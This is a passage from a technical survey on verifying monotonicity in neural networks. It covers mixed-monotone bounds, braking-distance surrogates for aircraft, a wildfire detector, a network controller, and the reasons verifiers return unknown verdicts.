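These results also weaken one of the original arguments for training with a verifier, that networks with non-negative weights perform poorly. Liu and colleagues reported 67.3% accuracy on COMPAS for such networks, but Sartor and colleagues reached 69.3% with non-negative weights and sigmoid units, slightly better than the certified networks. Liu and colleagues' 2020 baseline used the same structure as the certified networks, so the convexity of ReLUs probably limited it more than the constraint on the weights did.

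A network that has passed the check is guaranteed to be monotonic, so Sartor and colleagues go too far when they place certification among methods that "do not guarantee monotonicity". Their description does fit the training penalty. Verification is also still needed when an engineer receives a finished network from a supplier, or when monotonicity is required only in part of the input range.

### Mixed-monotone networks and corner points

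If a network is monotone in all its inputs, its lowest and highest outputs over a box of inputs occur at two opposite corners. Two ordinary runs therefore give the exact output range. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, published in October, extend this shortcut to networks that both rise and fall. They build the network as a difference, f = p − q, where p and q are monotone networks. If a is the corner with the lowest value of every input and b the corner with the highest, every output in the box lies between

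p(a) − q(b) and p(b) − q(a).

The tightness of these bounds depends on how training divides the function between p and q. Fingerhut and colleagues give an example in which the function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. With p(x) = x and q(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1), the computed range is [−2, 2]. With p(x) = min(x, 1) and q(x) = ReLU(x − 1), it is [−1, 1]. The true range is [0, 1], but no choice of p and q can give an interval narrower than 2, because the width must be at least the function's total movement, which here is one unit up and one unit down.

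Because the width of the computed range is easy to calculate, training can penalise it directly. On one benchmark, a moderate penalty brought the range to within 0.5% of the smallest possible width with no loss of accuracy. A heavy penalty flattened the function itself, and on a model of connected water tanks it reduced the share of variation that the network explained from more than 99.9% to 86%.

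On eight-layer networks, the corner method took 0.21 milliseconds, while α-CROWN, the bound-optimising method in α,β-CROWN, took 4.3 seconds. The corner method's ranges were 5.1% wider. It did much worse on shallow networks. With two layers, its ranges were almost six times as wide as the range of sampled outputs, compared with 1.08 times for zonotopes on ordinary networks. Simple interval propagation gives the same bounds as the corner method on these networks but took about ten times as long.

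Fingerhut and colleagues bound the outputs of f by writing it as p − q, where p and q are both monotone. Their method does not check whether f itself is monotone, but the construction does limit how far f can fall as inputs rise. Within a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, p can't fall as inputs rise, so any fall in f must come from a rise in q and is at most q(b) − q(a).

For the dipping network, p(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) and q(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1.5) give a limit of 1.5. Using p(x) = min(2·ReLU(x − 1), 1) and q(x) = ReLU(x − 1.5) instead gives 0.5, which is exactly how far the output falls. The limit proves strict monotonicity only when q is constant over the whole box. If the requirement allows a small tolerance, evaluating q twice can be enough to prove that the requirement holds for every pair of inputs in the box.

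## Aeronautical surrogate models: measuring how much of the input space violates monotonicity

Retraining, monotone envelopes and monotone designs all change the network or its predictions. An engineer who has to keep a finished network unchanged can instead find out where it violates monotonicity and how large that region is. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) do this for a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. They compute lower and upper bounds on its "non-monotonic space coverage", the share of the input space where it violates monotonicity.

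The method first appeared in a conference paper, *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022). The steps and figures below come from Vidot's doctoral thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022).

### Why a surrogate may have to be monotone

A surrogate network learns to reproduce the results of a slow engineering computation. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry now routinely uses such networks, for example in structural analysis. The slides *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describe a research prototype that predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft from 216 loads, and they list monotonicity in some inputs among the requirements for surrogates.

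For braking distance, the slow computation is a physical model. Experts can judge whether its equations are right, so Vidot expects no difficulty in qualifying it. But it needs too much computation to run on board. A network is fast enough, but its predictions don't automatically follow the physics. Braking distance should not fall when the runway goes from dry to wet or when a brake deteriorates. Training makes the network approximately accurate, and small errors can reverse the order of two close values. Suppose the physical model gives 1,500 metres on a dry runway and 1,510 on a wet one. If the network's estimate is 8 metres too high for the dry runway and 8 metres too low for the wet one, it predicts 1,508 metres on the dry runway and 1,502 on the wet one.

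A system could use such an estimate to warn pilots when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Airbus (2022) notes that underestimates and overestimates have different consequences. An overestimate might lead the crew to abandon a safe landing and go around, while an underestimate might leave them without a warning.

### Inputs that come in steps

The braking network has 15 inputs and two ReLU layers, of 30 and 29 units. Two of the inputs are continuous and 13 are discrete. Ten of the discrete inputs describe the aircraft's four brakes. Each brake is in one of five modes, which experts on the system rank from best to worst: normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. For each mode, the network receives the number of brakes in that mode and the difference between the left-side and right-side counts.

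When one brake goes from normal to altered, the count of normal brakes falls and the count of altered brakes rises, so the property can't treat these inputs one at a time. Vidot defines an order on whole brake states. One state is worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode. Some states are not comparable. For instance, a single altered brake on the left is neither better nor worse than a single altered brake on the right.

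The ten inputs identify the two modes present on each side, but not which brake has which mode. That leaves 15 possibilities per side and 15 × 15 = 225 brake states. Among these there are 10,800 pairs in which the second state is worse than the first. (On one side, 105 ordered pairs have a second state at least as bad as the first. Squaring 105 gives 11,025, and 225 of those pairs compare a state with itself.)

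For each such pair, with S₂ worse than S₁, the property is

h(S₁, r) ≤ h(S₂, r) for every permitted r,

where h is the predicted braking distance and r stands for the other five inputs.

Discrete inputs also make slope checks too strict. Suppose the input of the dipping network, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 1.5), is the number of faulty brakes and can only be 0, 1 or 2. The outputs are 0, 0 and 0.5, so they never fall as the number of faults rises. But the slope is −1 between 1.5 and 2, so a slope check would reject the network because of inputs that can't occur. A MILP can avoid this error by treating the discrete inputs as integer variables and comparing outputs exactly, only at permitted inputs.

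### Two queries for each part

Vidot divides the space into parts. Each part consists of one pair of comparable brake states and a range for every other input. The solver receives two copies of the network with the same r, using the MILP encoding of ReLUs from the previous section, and answers up to two queries:

1. Is there an r in this part for which h(S₁, r) ≥ h(S₂, r) + ε? Such an r violates the property.
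2. Is there an r in this part for which h(S₁, r) ≤ h(S₂, r)? Such an r obeys it.

| Violating r exists | Obeying r exists | Label for the part |
|---|---|---|
| no | not asked | monotone |
| yes | yes | mixed |
| yes | no | violating throughout |

The small margin ε stops the solver from counting equal outputs as a violation. It also means a part labeled "monotone" may still contain violations smaller than ε.

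"Mixed" means the solver has found both a violating and an obeying example, whereas "unknown" would describe a time-out. Vidot lists time-outs as a possible solver response, but the printed algorithm has no branch for them. Followed literally, it would label a part as monotone if the first query timed out, and as violating throughout if only the second did. Either error could make a bound wrong. Treating parts where a query timed out as undecided, together with the mixed ones, would keep both bounds correct, though further apart.

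Vidot describes monotonicity as harder to verify than robustness because it is a global property. In Wurm's worst-case analysis, the two problems are equally hard and the same solvers apply. Monotonicity can still be harder to verify in practice, because a query over the whole input space usually leaves more ReLUs undecided than a query over a small neighbourhood. Dividing the space reduces this difference.

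### From labels to a lower and an upper bound

A simpler network might have three inputs: the runway's state (dry or wet), the aircraft's speed and its weight. Dividing the speed and weight ranges into ten intervals each gives 100 equal cells. In each cell, the solver checks whether the predicted distance on a wet runway is ever shorter than on a dry one.

Suppose the verifier proves 90 cells monotone, proves that 4 violate monotonicity throughout, and leaves 6 undecided. The share of the input space that violates monotonicity is at least 4%, from those four cells, and at most 10%, because violations can lie only in those four cells or the six undecided ones.

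To narrow this interval, cut each undecided cell into four, which gives 24 smaller cells with 0.25% of the space each. The results might look like this:

| Round | Cells checked | Size of each | Monotone | Violating throughout | Undecided | Bounds on the violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 90 | 4 | 6 | 4% to 10% |
| 2 | 24 | 0.25% | 8 | 4 | 12 | 5% to 8% |
| 3 | 48 | 0.0625% | 16 | 8 | 24 | 5.5% to 7% |

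In the second round, the four new violating cells raise the lower bound by 1 percentage point, and the eight new monotone cells reduce the upper bound by 2. The gap between the bounds always equals the total size of the undecided cells. Proven cells keep their labels, so further rounds can't reduce the lower bound or raise the upper one.

A single query over the whole space would return "invalid" and one counterexample, the same verdict it would return for a network that fails at almost every speed and weight. The interval distinguishes these cases, and it can also show whether the network meets a numerical limit on violations. The first round is enough to show that the network meets a limit of 12% of the space and fails a limit of 3%. A limit of 6% is still undecided after three rounds, so the solver has to continue.

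The engineer also gets a map of the cells, which shows where to add training data. After retraining, a second analysis can show whether the network has improved. An interval of 1% to 2%, for example, would prove that the violating share had fallen, because it lies entirely below 5.5% to 7%.

### Results for the braking network

Vidot ran five rounds on the braking network. The first split the space only by pairs of brake states, the second enumerated the other three discrete inputs, and the last three divided the two continuous ranges more and more finely.

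| Round | Newly split inputs | Parts in the full partition | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brake states | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | other discrete inputs | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | continuous inputs | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | continuous inputs, finer | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | continuous inputs, finer still | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

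In the first round, the solver proved the property for 9,550 pairs of brake states at every value of the other inputs. Another 1,247 pairs satisfied it at some values and violated it at others. The remaining three violated it at every value, which means the network always ranks those changes in the brakes the wrong way round. Vidot draws the brake states as a graph in which engineers can look up such changes.

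From the third round on, the gap between the bounds roughly halved each time, from 0.83 to 0.43 to 0.22 percentage points. This is expected with two continuous inputs, because the mixed parts lie along the curve where the network switches from satisfying the property to violating it. Halving the sides of the parts doubles the number along the curve but quarters the area of each, so their total area halves.

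The whole analysis took less than ten hours on an eight-core laptop, using the solver Gurobi. Each round re-examined only the mixed parts, so the solver checked roughly 940,000 parts instead of 104 million, averaging less than 0.04 seconds each. This speed was possible only because the network was small. Vidot says complete methods like this one are still used mainly on shallow networks, and suggests tightening the bounds on each ReLU's input to speed up the solver.

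The method also covers only monotonicity in discrete inputs. Braking distance should presumably rise with speed, for example, but speed is continuous, so these results don't cover that. Vidot proposes extending the method to continuous inputs with conditions on the slope.

Vidot measures violations instead of forbidding them because strict monotonicity might reduce accuracy and put a product's release at risk. The later monotone designs in the previous section weaken this argument. To use one of those designs here, engineers would have to change the brake inputs, since the current counts can rise or fall as brakes deteriorate. They could count the brakes on each side that are in the altered state or worse, the emergency state or worse, and so on. These counts never fall as brakes deteriorate, so a network that is monotone in them would respect the order on brake states.

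### Braking distance by abstract interpretation

*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* (Urban, 2025) applies abstract interpretation to a toy runway warning network with 12 ReLUs and six inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope). The network compares the braking distance with the runway length and recommends landing or going around.

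One property requires the network to recommend landing for every permitted input when the runway length is 2,500. The analysis proves this if the score for landing minus the score for going around is always positive. Urban compares four ways of bounding the difference:

| Method | Computed range of the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −6,171 to 5,000 | no proof |
| Symbolic formulas | −6,171 to 5,000 | no proof |
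| DeepPoly (lines above and below each ReLU) | −1,425 to 9,072 | no proof |
| Symbolic formulas and DeepPoly together | 670 to 5,000 | proof |

The combined method keeps the tighter range at each unit and uses it in later layers, so its lower limit is higher than that of either method alone. Taking the better of the two final limits would give −1,425, which is too low for a proof.

Urban does not check monotonicity, but a second property is closely related to it. This property requires that changing only the altitude never changes the recommendation. Like monotonicity, it compares two runs that differ in a chosen input, but it requires the two results to be equal, whereas monotonicity allows a change in one direction.

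To check this property, the analysis divides the ranges of the other five inputs into parts. A part needs no further analysis if one recommendation is certain throughout it at every altitude. Otherwise, the analysis works backwards from each recommendation to the inputs that could produce it, and looks for two inputs that differ only in altitude but could produce different recommendations. When parts could be no smaller than half of each input's range, intervals completed the analysis for 46.9% of the input space and the combined method for 90.6%. When parts could be as small as a quarter of each range, the combined method completed the analysis for 100% of the input space in about two seconds.

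Unlike Vidot's percentages, these give the share of the space that the analysis could handle, not the share that violates the property. Reaching 100% therefore did not mean that the network passed. In one counterexample, weight, temperature, speed and wind are at the top of their ranges, slope is at the bottom of its range, and changing only the altitude changes the recommendation.

Splitting the input space can make approximate bounds looser. With DeepPoly, the range of one output over the whole input space ran from −1,362 to 3,886. The first splits narrowed it slightly, but a later one widened it to between −2,159 and 4,480. This is probably because DeepPoly chooses the line below each undecided ReLU by a fixed rule based on the unit's range, so a small change in that range can switch it to a less suitable line. Splitting cannot loosen the bounds from exact MILP queries, because shrinking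 a part only removes candidates from the search.

### Network-control policies beyond the training data

Global monotonicity queries have also exposed a failure in a mobile-network controller. In *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023) studied policies that learn by trial and error with rewards. One was CMARS, which they had developed to divide radio capacity among groups of users called tenants. It has 19 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units. It scores 30 possible allocations for a tenant and chooses the highest-scoring one.

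The chosen allocation jumps from one whole number to another, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't reveal a violation. Zangooei and colleagues used a two-copy encoding in Gurobi and added a whole-number variable for each allocation to mark the highest score. They chose Gurobi because they couldn't enter these variables through the interfaces of the specialised verifiers Marabou and CROWN. The search covered the entire permitted input space, not just points near recorded data.

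They tested two monotonicity properties:

- **Channel compensation:** if a tenant's wireless signal gets worse, its allocation should not fall. The solver proved this.
- **Multiplexing gain:** if demand from other tenants falls, the tenant's allocation should not fall. The solver found a counterexample.

The counterexample was an unusual but important situation that was missing from the training set. A test set from the same source could easily have omitted it too.

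The study doesn't measure how common such violations are. Vidot's method could in principle do so, but even cutting each of the 19 inputs in half would split the input space into 524,288 parts. With two hidden layers of 32 units and 15 possible allocations, the queries took 0.87 seconds, but larger layers could increase this to hours.

### Whether a small share can contain the dangerous inputs

Serious violations can occur even when the percentage is low. In the 100-cell example, the four violating cells could be the corner with the highest speeds and weights, where an underestimate is especially dangerous. Urban's counterexample lies in such a corner, and the one for CMARS was in a region that the training data did not cover. Vidot's percentage gives each part the same weight, regardless of how often aircraft encounter those conditions or how much harm an error there could do.

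The percentage is also a share of comparisons, not of landings. At the upper bound of 1.61%, an average of about 174 of the 10,800 pairs of brake states violate the property per setting of the other inputs. Each pair contains two states, so 174 pairs could be enough to include all 225 brake states. The share of landings whose estimate is part of a violation could therefore be much larger than 1.61%.

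The map of violating and mixed parts answers the objection better than the percentage does. Vidot suggests combining the map with runtime assurance, described in a 2020 NASA paper, in which a monitor detects situations where the network may be unsafe and switches to a function that engineers can certify by conventional means. Here, the monitor could switch whenever an input belongs to a violating or mixed part. Among the remaining inputs, the solver has proved every comparison to within ε. The size of the flagged region would determine how often the aircraft needs the fallback. If the fallback is much less accurate than the network, even a safe arrangement could produce too many unnecessary warnings.

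The map doesn't show how large the violations are. Vidot plans to measure this by integrating h(S₁, r) − h(S₂, r) over the violating region. But an integral can hide a severe error in a small area. A violation of 500 metres over 0.1% of the space and one of 5 metres over 10% both add 0.5 metres to the average over the whole space. Reporting the largest violation in each part would distinguish these cases. A MILP solver could find it by maximising h(S₁, r) − h(S₂, r) under the existing constraints.

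Monotonicity also differs from safety. Suppose the true braking distances are 1,500 metres on a dry runway and 1,600 on a wet one. Predictions of 1,700 and 1,650 metres violate monotonicity, but both are overestimates, so neither would make a runway seem long enough when it is too short. Predictions of 1,300 and 1,400 metres satisfy monotonicity, but both are 200 metres too short. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* defines a braking-distance surrogate as safe when it overestimates the reference model, and bounds the probability that this holds. Engineers need a separate check of this kind even in parts of the input space where the solver has proved the network monotone.

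## The wildfire detector: monotonicity along one line of inputs

The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between industry and academia, checks a wildfire detector along straight lines through its input space. Each line represents one target in front of one background, and moving along it makes the target more intense. Vidot's method of dividing the whole input space cannot work for a network that takes images as input, because halving the range of each of 1,250 pixel values just once would create 2¹²⁵⁰ parts.

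### A detector that outputs a score

*veriFIRE* (2022) describes the system as an airborne platform for wildfire detection with two neural networks. The project team published the monotonicity study in June 2026. The network in that study takes a two-channel infrared image of 25 by 25 pixels and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold.

The network is strictly a detector rather than a regressor, because its purpose is a yes-or-no decision. But the requirement applies to its score, which should not fall as the target grows more intense, so a verifier can treat the network like any other regressor.

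The network's last step is a sigmoid, which earlier sections described as an obstacle for some verifiers. It causes no problem in this position because it is strictly increasing and so never changes which of two values is larger. Engineers can remove it and compare its inputs instead.

The detector has 92,481 parameters, in three convolutional layers and two ordinary ones. After each convolution, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. The hidden layers compute 39,552 values for every image, not counting the pooling.

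### A layer that turns one number into an image

The team builds a separate query for each pair of a background b and a target pattern t:

1. A new linear layer takes a single number s as its input. Its weights are the pixel values of t and its biases are those of b, so its output is the image b + s·t.
2. The detector f reads that image. Together, the layer and the detector form a network with one input, g(s) = f(b + s·t).
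3. The verifier analyses g for every s from 1 to a maximum, which the team set to 2. At s = 1 the target has its original intensity, and at s = 2 it is twice as intense.

The added layer requires no training or approximation. It adds no kinks, since a linear layer followed by a convolution is still linear. The weighted sum at each unit in the first convolution changes at a constant rate with s, so a ReLU there can switch at most once along the line.

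An image of two pixels is enough to show the effect. Take the detector

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − 3) − 1.5·ReLU(x₂ − 4),

with background (2, 1) and target (1, 2). The new layer outputs the image (2 + s, 1 + 2s), and substituting this into f gives

g(s) = 2·ReLU(s − 1) − 3·ReLU(s − 1.5).

This is the dipping network from the first section, whose output never drops below 0.

Without the new layer, a verifier would have to give each pixel its own range, from 3 to 4 for the first and from 3 to 5 for the second. It would then find that f falls to −1.5 at the image (3, 5). That image combines the first pixel of the faintest target with the second pixel of the brightest one, and no value of s produces it.

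### What the constraint compares

A query with one free number can compare the score only with a fixed value. To express the requirement, that value has to be the score at the original intensity, so the constraint is

g(s) ≥ g(1) for every s from 1 to 2.

This is a reference-point property. It compares each intensity with the starting one, but not with the others. *veriFIRE* had originally stated a stronger requirement, "local consistency", for pairs of intensities:

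g(s) ≤ g(s′) whenever 1 ≤ s ≤ s′ ≤ 2.

The two-pixel detector satisfies the first constraint but violates the second, because its score decreases as s increases from 1.5 to 2. A valid verdict in the 2026 study therefore rules out a score below the original one, but not a score that rises and then partly falls back.

There are at least two ways to check the stronger requirement without a two-copy encoding. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by the verifier's developers, describes one of them, which is to add steps to the network that compute its slope and then bound the slope like any other output.

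The other way is to compute g exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every point on a line where a piecewise linear network changes slope. It works through the network layer by layer, adding the points where each layer's units switch. For the two-pixel detector it would return s = 1, 1.5 and 2, with outputs 0, 1 and 0.5. Comparing neighbouring outputs decides the pairwise property and shows where the score falls and by how much. ExactLine supports convolutions, max-pooling and the other standard layers in the wildfire detector.

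Neither constraint has any margin at the reference point, which was also true of the bearing-life properties. Li and colleagues face the same problem when proving that a controlled system settles to a resting point, because the quantity that must shrink is already zero there. Their example allows a tolerance of 0.000001.

### Results for 2,011 pairs

The team ran α,β-CROWN on 2,011 pairs of backgrounds and targets, giving each query one processor and 64 gigabytes of memory. The verifier proved the property for 1,134 pairs (56.4%) and found counterexamples for the other 877 (43.6%). Each query took less than five minutes.

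Valid verdicts took 237 seconds on average and invalid ones 212. The team attributes the difference to the extra work of proving the property over the whole interval. The difference is surprisingly small. In the usual sequence that Li and colleagues describe, the verifier first searches for a counterexample from many starting points and, if it finds one, stops before computing any bounds. Either most of the time went into preparation that every query needs, or the first search missed many violations that the verifier found only later, while splitting the interval.

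The detector can violate monotonicity without missing a fire, so the 44% failure rate is not a rate of missed fires. For example, a score that falls from 0.99 to 0.98 as the target brightens violates the property, even though both scores may be well above the threshold. A valid verdict doesn't guarantee detection either, since a score that stays at 0.1 for every intensity also passes. The verdict counts don't show how far the score fell in the 877 cases.

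To improve the detector, the engineers trace each counterexample to the background texture or target configuration that causes the failure, then add training data of that kind and retrain. An average accuracy figure would not reveal these cases. The team considers the method not yet ready for routine use in development, partly because industrial models are often larger than this one.

### Why one free input makes the detector tractable

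If all 39,552 hidden values came from ReLUs, there would be 2³⁹⁵⁵² combinations of on and off. A straight line passes through very few of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur show that each layer can cut each existing piece of the line at most about once per unit. For layers of the detector's size, and ignoring the pooling, the line has at most roughly 10¹³ pieces.

Real networks have far fewer pieces than that limit allows. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. In their experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits, the number of pieces stayed close to the number of units throughout training. If the wildfire detector behaves similarly, a line through its input space has at most tens of thousands of pieces. ExactLine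 often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Branch and bound doesn't need to visit every piece. α,β-CROWN can split either the units or the input range, and splitting the range takes little computation when there is only one input. Ten rounds of halving cut the interval from 1 to 2 into 1,024 parts, each less than a thousandth wide. The same resolution in four inputs would take about a trillion parts. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

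These are observations about typical networks, not guarantees. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input and one output. The difficulty comes from the number of layers. ExactLine takes polynomial time when that number is fixed, but the exponent grows with each added layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid such growth in general.

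Even with only one number to vary, testing thousands of intensities does not replace a proof, because a narrow failure can lie between the samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur found one in a collision-avoidance network. Along a line where the network mostly advised a weak left turn, they used ExactLine to find a stretch where it advised a strong left turn, which a sampled plot of the same line had missed.

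### Straight lines, curves and learned layers

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, had already placed layers of this kind in front of image classifiers, with inputs for hue, lightness or rotation. On one network, using a separate range for each pixel, they could certify lightness changes of up to 0.001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This rose to 0.047 with the added layer, and to 0.244 when they also split the lightness range into parts. The true limit can't have been much higher, because a grid search found misclassified images at 0.263.

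Rotation was much harder, although it too has only one input. On another network for the same kind of images, the method certified rotations of just 0.006° without splitting and 14.81° with heavy splitting. A rotating image follows a curved path through pixel space. A single pass of linear bounds also covers every blend of the images on that path, and a blend of two rotated images may look like neither. The wildfire queries avoid this problem because scaling a target's intensity moves the image along a straight line, where any blend of two images is another image on the line.

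Several competition benchmarks use added layers with more inputs. In one benchmark from *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, 16 numbers describe smooth changes in brightness across an image, and the networks have 363,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues list two benchmarks that put a trained image generator in front of another network. In one, the second network steers a taxiing aircraft, and the four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings.

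The veriFIRE team also tried a trained generator for a second property, which requires the score to stay above a threshold for every permitted blur. The sensor manufacturer's formula for blur contains operations that verifiers don't support, so the team trained a network of 18,521 parameters to imitate it. The network's four inputs are the target's horizontal and vertical offset, the spread of the blur and the intensity. It outputs a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which a fixed layer places in the middle of the background.

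| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Free inputs | 1 | 4 |
| Hardware per query | one processor | one graphics processor |
| Valid | 1,134 | 548 |
| Invalid | 877 | 212 |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time, valid | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time, invalid | 212 s | 44 s |

The blur queries had a time limit of four hours, and 62% of them reached it. The team reports an average of 2,188 seconds for all blur queries, but that figure matches the other numbers only if each time-out counts as zero seconds. If each time-out counts as four hours, the average is about three hours. The number of queries is also unclear, because the team describes 1,698 backgrounds but the verdicts add up to 2,011.

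A trained generator also weakens the guarantee. The team checked that its errors on training and validation data were smaller than the sensor's noise, but the error could be larger between those samples. A valid verdict applies to the patches the generator produces, which may differ from those given by the manufacturer's formula. The team plans to verify the generator as well. The intensity queries don't have this weakness, because their added layer is exact.

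### What lies off the line

Each valid verdict covers infinitely many images, but all of them lie on one line segment in a space of 1,250 dimensions. The verdict proves nothing about images with a different target or with a background that differs by even one pixel. It also doesn't cover intensities below the original or above twice its value.

The query multiplies every pixel of a fixed pattern by the same factor, but a real fire may also spread to more pixels or change shape as it intensifies. Smoke or sensor noise could alter the background at the same time. Each of these changes would need its own inputs, and the blur experiment shows how quickly a richer query can become too hard to verify.

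Any claim about new images has to be statistical, as with the local properties at test points in the bearing study. If the 2,011 pairs were independent samples of what the aircraft will encounter, the property would hold for between 54% and 59% of new pairs, with 95% confidence. That assumption is as doubtful for images from one flight as it is for windows from one bearing. *veriFIRE* also defined a broader property, "global consistency", but did not prove it.

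## Why some properties come back unknown

α,β-CROWN decided all 2,011 intensity queries for the wildfire detector but left 1,251 blur queries undecided. Those queries ran out of time. A property can also come back unknown for reasons that extra time doesn't fix.

Two numbers help to identify why a property comes back unknown. For an output that should rise, a reference-point property holds exactly when m, the smallest value of f(x) − f(x₀) over all permitted x, is at least 0. A proof attempt computes a lower bound L on m. Running the network on samples gives an upper bound S on m, which is the smallest difference found so far. The verdict is valid if L ≥ 0, invalid if S < 0, and unknown if L < 0 ≤ S.

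| Cause | How to recognise it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose relaxation | L is well below 0 but rises sharply when the range is cut | tighter bounds, splitting |
| Time or memory limit | L is still rising when the run stops | longer run, more memory, smaller range |
| Violation too small for sampling | L settles below 0 however small the parts are | search inside the parts that stay open |
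| Margin of exactly zero | L stays within rounding error of 0 | tolerance, or shifts that start above zero |
| Information lost between two copies | L stays below 0 wherever both inputs share a range | bounds on the difference between the copies |
| Unsupported operation | the tool stops with an error and gives no L | exact rewriting, another tool |
| Smooth activation | L creeps towards 0 as the parts shrink | splitting, if the margin is above zero |

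These causes overlap. For instance, a time-out in a complete verifier often means that the relaxation was loose and the verifier ran out of time to tighten it.

### Loose bounds, time limits and thin violations

The relaxation of network h from the bearing-life section is loose, with L = −0.75 and S = 0, and a single cut at x = 1 is enough to prove the property. An engineer can run the same test on a real query by cutting the range once and comparing the new limits with the old one.

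Running the network on sample inputs helps to interpret a failed proof. Shi and colleagues could prove that predicted income rises with capital gains for only 5 of 100 people. Testing a few capital-gains values for each of the other 95 would reveal any obvious violations. The remaining cases would need tighter bounds.

The blur queries that came back unknown ran out of time. Valid verdicts took 8,014 seconds on average, more than half of the four-hour limit, while invalid ones took 44 seconds. The undecided properties are therefore more likely to be true but slow to prove than false, although some could have violations that are hard to find. Extra time helps less when a query has more inputs, because each round of halving creates more parts to check. Halving the range of all four blur inputs creates 16 times as many parts, so a query that needs one more round after four hours could take another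 64 hours.

Hitting a memory limit usually causes an error instead of a time-out. Branch and bound has to store every unresolved subproblem, so processing them in smaller batches may help where a longer run would not.

Violations confined to a narrow region of the input space are hard to find by sampling, but a failed proof can provide inputs to check. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, run the network on each candidate violation that their relaxation produces. If the candidate is not a real violation, they split the problem and try again.

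On the narrow-dip network, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 1.99), this approach finds the violation after one split. The relaxed program first gives a smallest slope of about −1.51 at x = 1, but the real slopes around that point are 0 and 2, so this is not a real violation. The approach then splits on the second unit, and in the case where that unit is on, the smallest relaxed slope is −1.02, at x = 1.99. The network outputs 1.98 at x = 1.99 and 1.97 at x = 2, which is a counterexample to monotonicity. Random sampling of pairs would probably have missed it.

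### Information lost between two copies

A pairwise query uses two copies of the network. A verifier that bounds each copy separately can fail even on f(x) = x. If x and x′ lie between 0 and 2, with x′ ≥ x, each output also lies between 0 and 2, so subtracting the ranges puts f(x′) − f(x) between −2 and 2. The −2 comes from x = 2 and x′ = 0, which x′ ≥ x rules out, but the verifier ignores that constraint when it subtracts the ranges, so it returns unknown.

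Splitting the range does not solve this. If [0, 2] is cut into n equal parts, separate bounds prove the property whenever x′ lies in a higher part than x. But when both lie in the same part, the computed difference runs from −2/n to 2/n, and the proof fails. These unproved pairs make up 1/n of all ordered pairs, so even 1,000 parts leave 0.1% unproved. They are also the pairs that matter most, because if f never falls within any part, it can't fall between parts either. Any move from one part to another can be divided at the borders into steps that each stay within one part.

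The remedy is to track the order of the inputs through the network. If x′ = x + d, with d between 0 and 2, then f(x′) − f(x) = d, which is never negative, so the verifier can prove the property without splitting.

*ReluDiff* (2020) describes the same problem in comparing two similar networks on the same input. In its example, subtracting one network's output range from the other's gives a range of −25.76 to 22.93 for the difference, which is too wide to be useful. This method can't prove that two networks agree even when they are identical.

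Linking only the inputs recovers part of the lost information. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) describes a verifier that computes linear bounds for each copy separately and then adds constraints between the inputs. A single ReLU with x and x′ between −1 and 1 shows what this misses:

| What the verifier uses | Computed range of ReLU(x′) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|
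| Separate intervals | −1 to 1 |
| Separate linear bounds, plus x′ ≥ x | −0.5 to 1 |
| The difference d = x′ − x | 0 to 2 |

The −0.5 occurs at x = x′ = 0, where the linear bounds allow one copy to output 0.5 and the other 0. Tracking the difference between the copies prevents this, because when a ReLU's input rises by d, its output rises by between 0 and d. Combining this with the separate intervals gives the difference's true range, 0 to 1.

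Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, has a variable for the difference between each pair of matching units. The bounds on the difference between two matching units' outputs are loose when the difference between their inputs could have either sign. Once the sign is fixed, the output difference must lie between 0 and the input difference, so SABRE splits on that sign instead of on whether one unit is on. In a small example, splitting on one unit bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, and splitting on a difference narrowed this to between −0.067 and 0.15. Across 817 problems, SABRE solved more queries than the methods it was compared with, and more efficiently.

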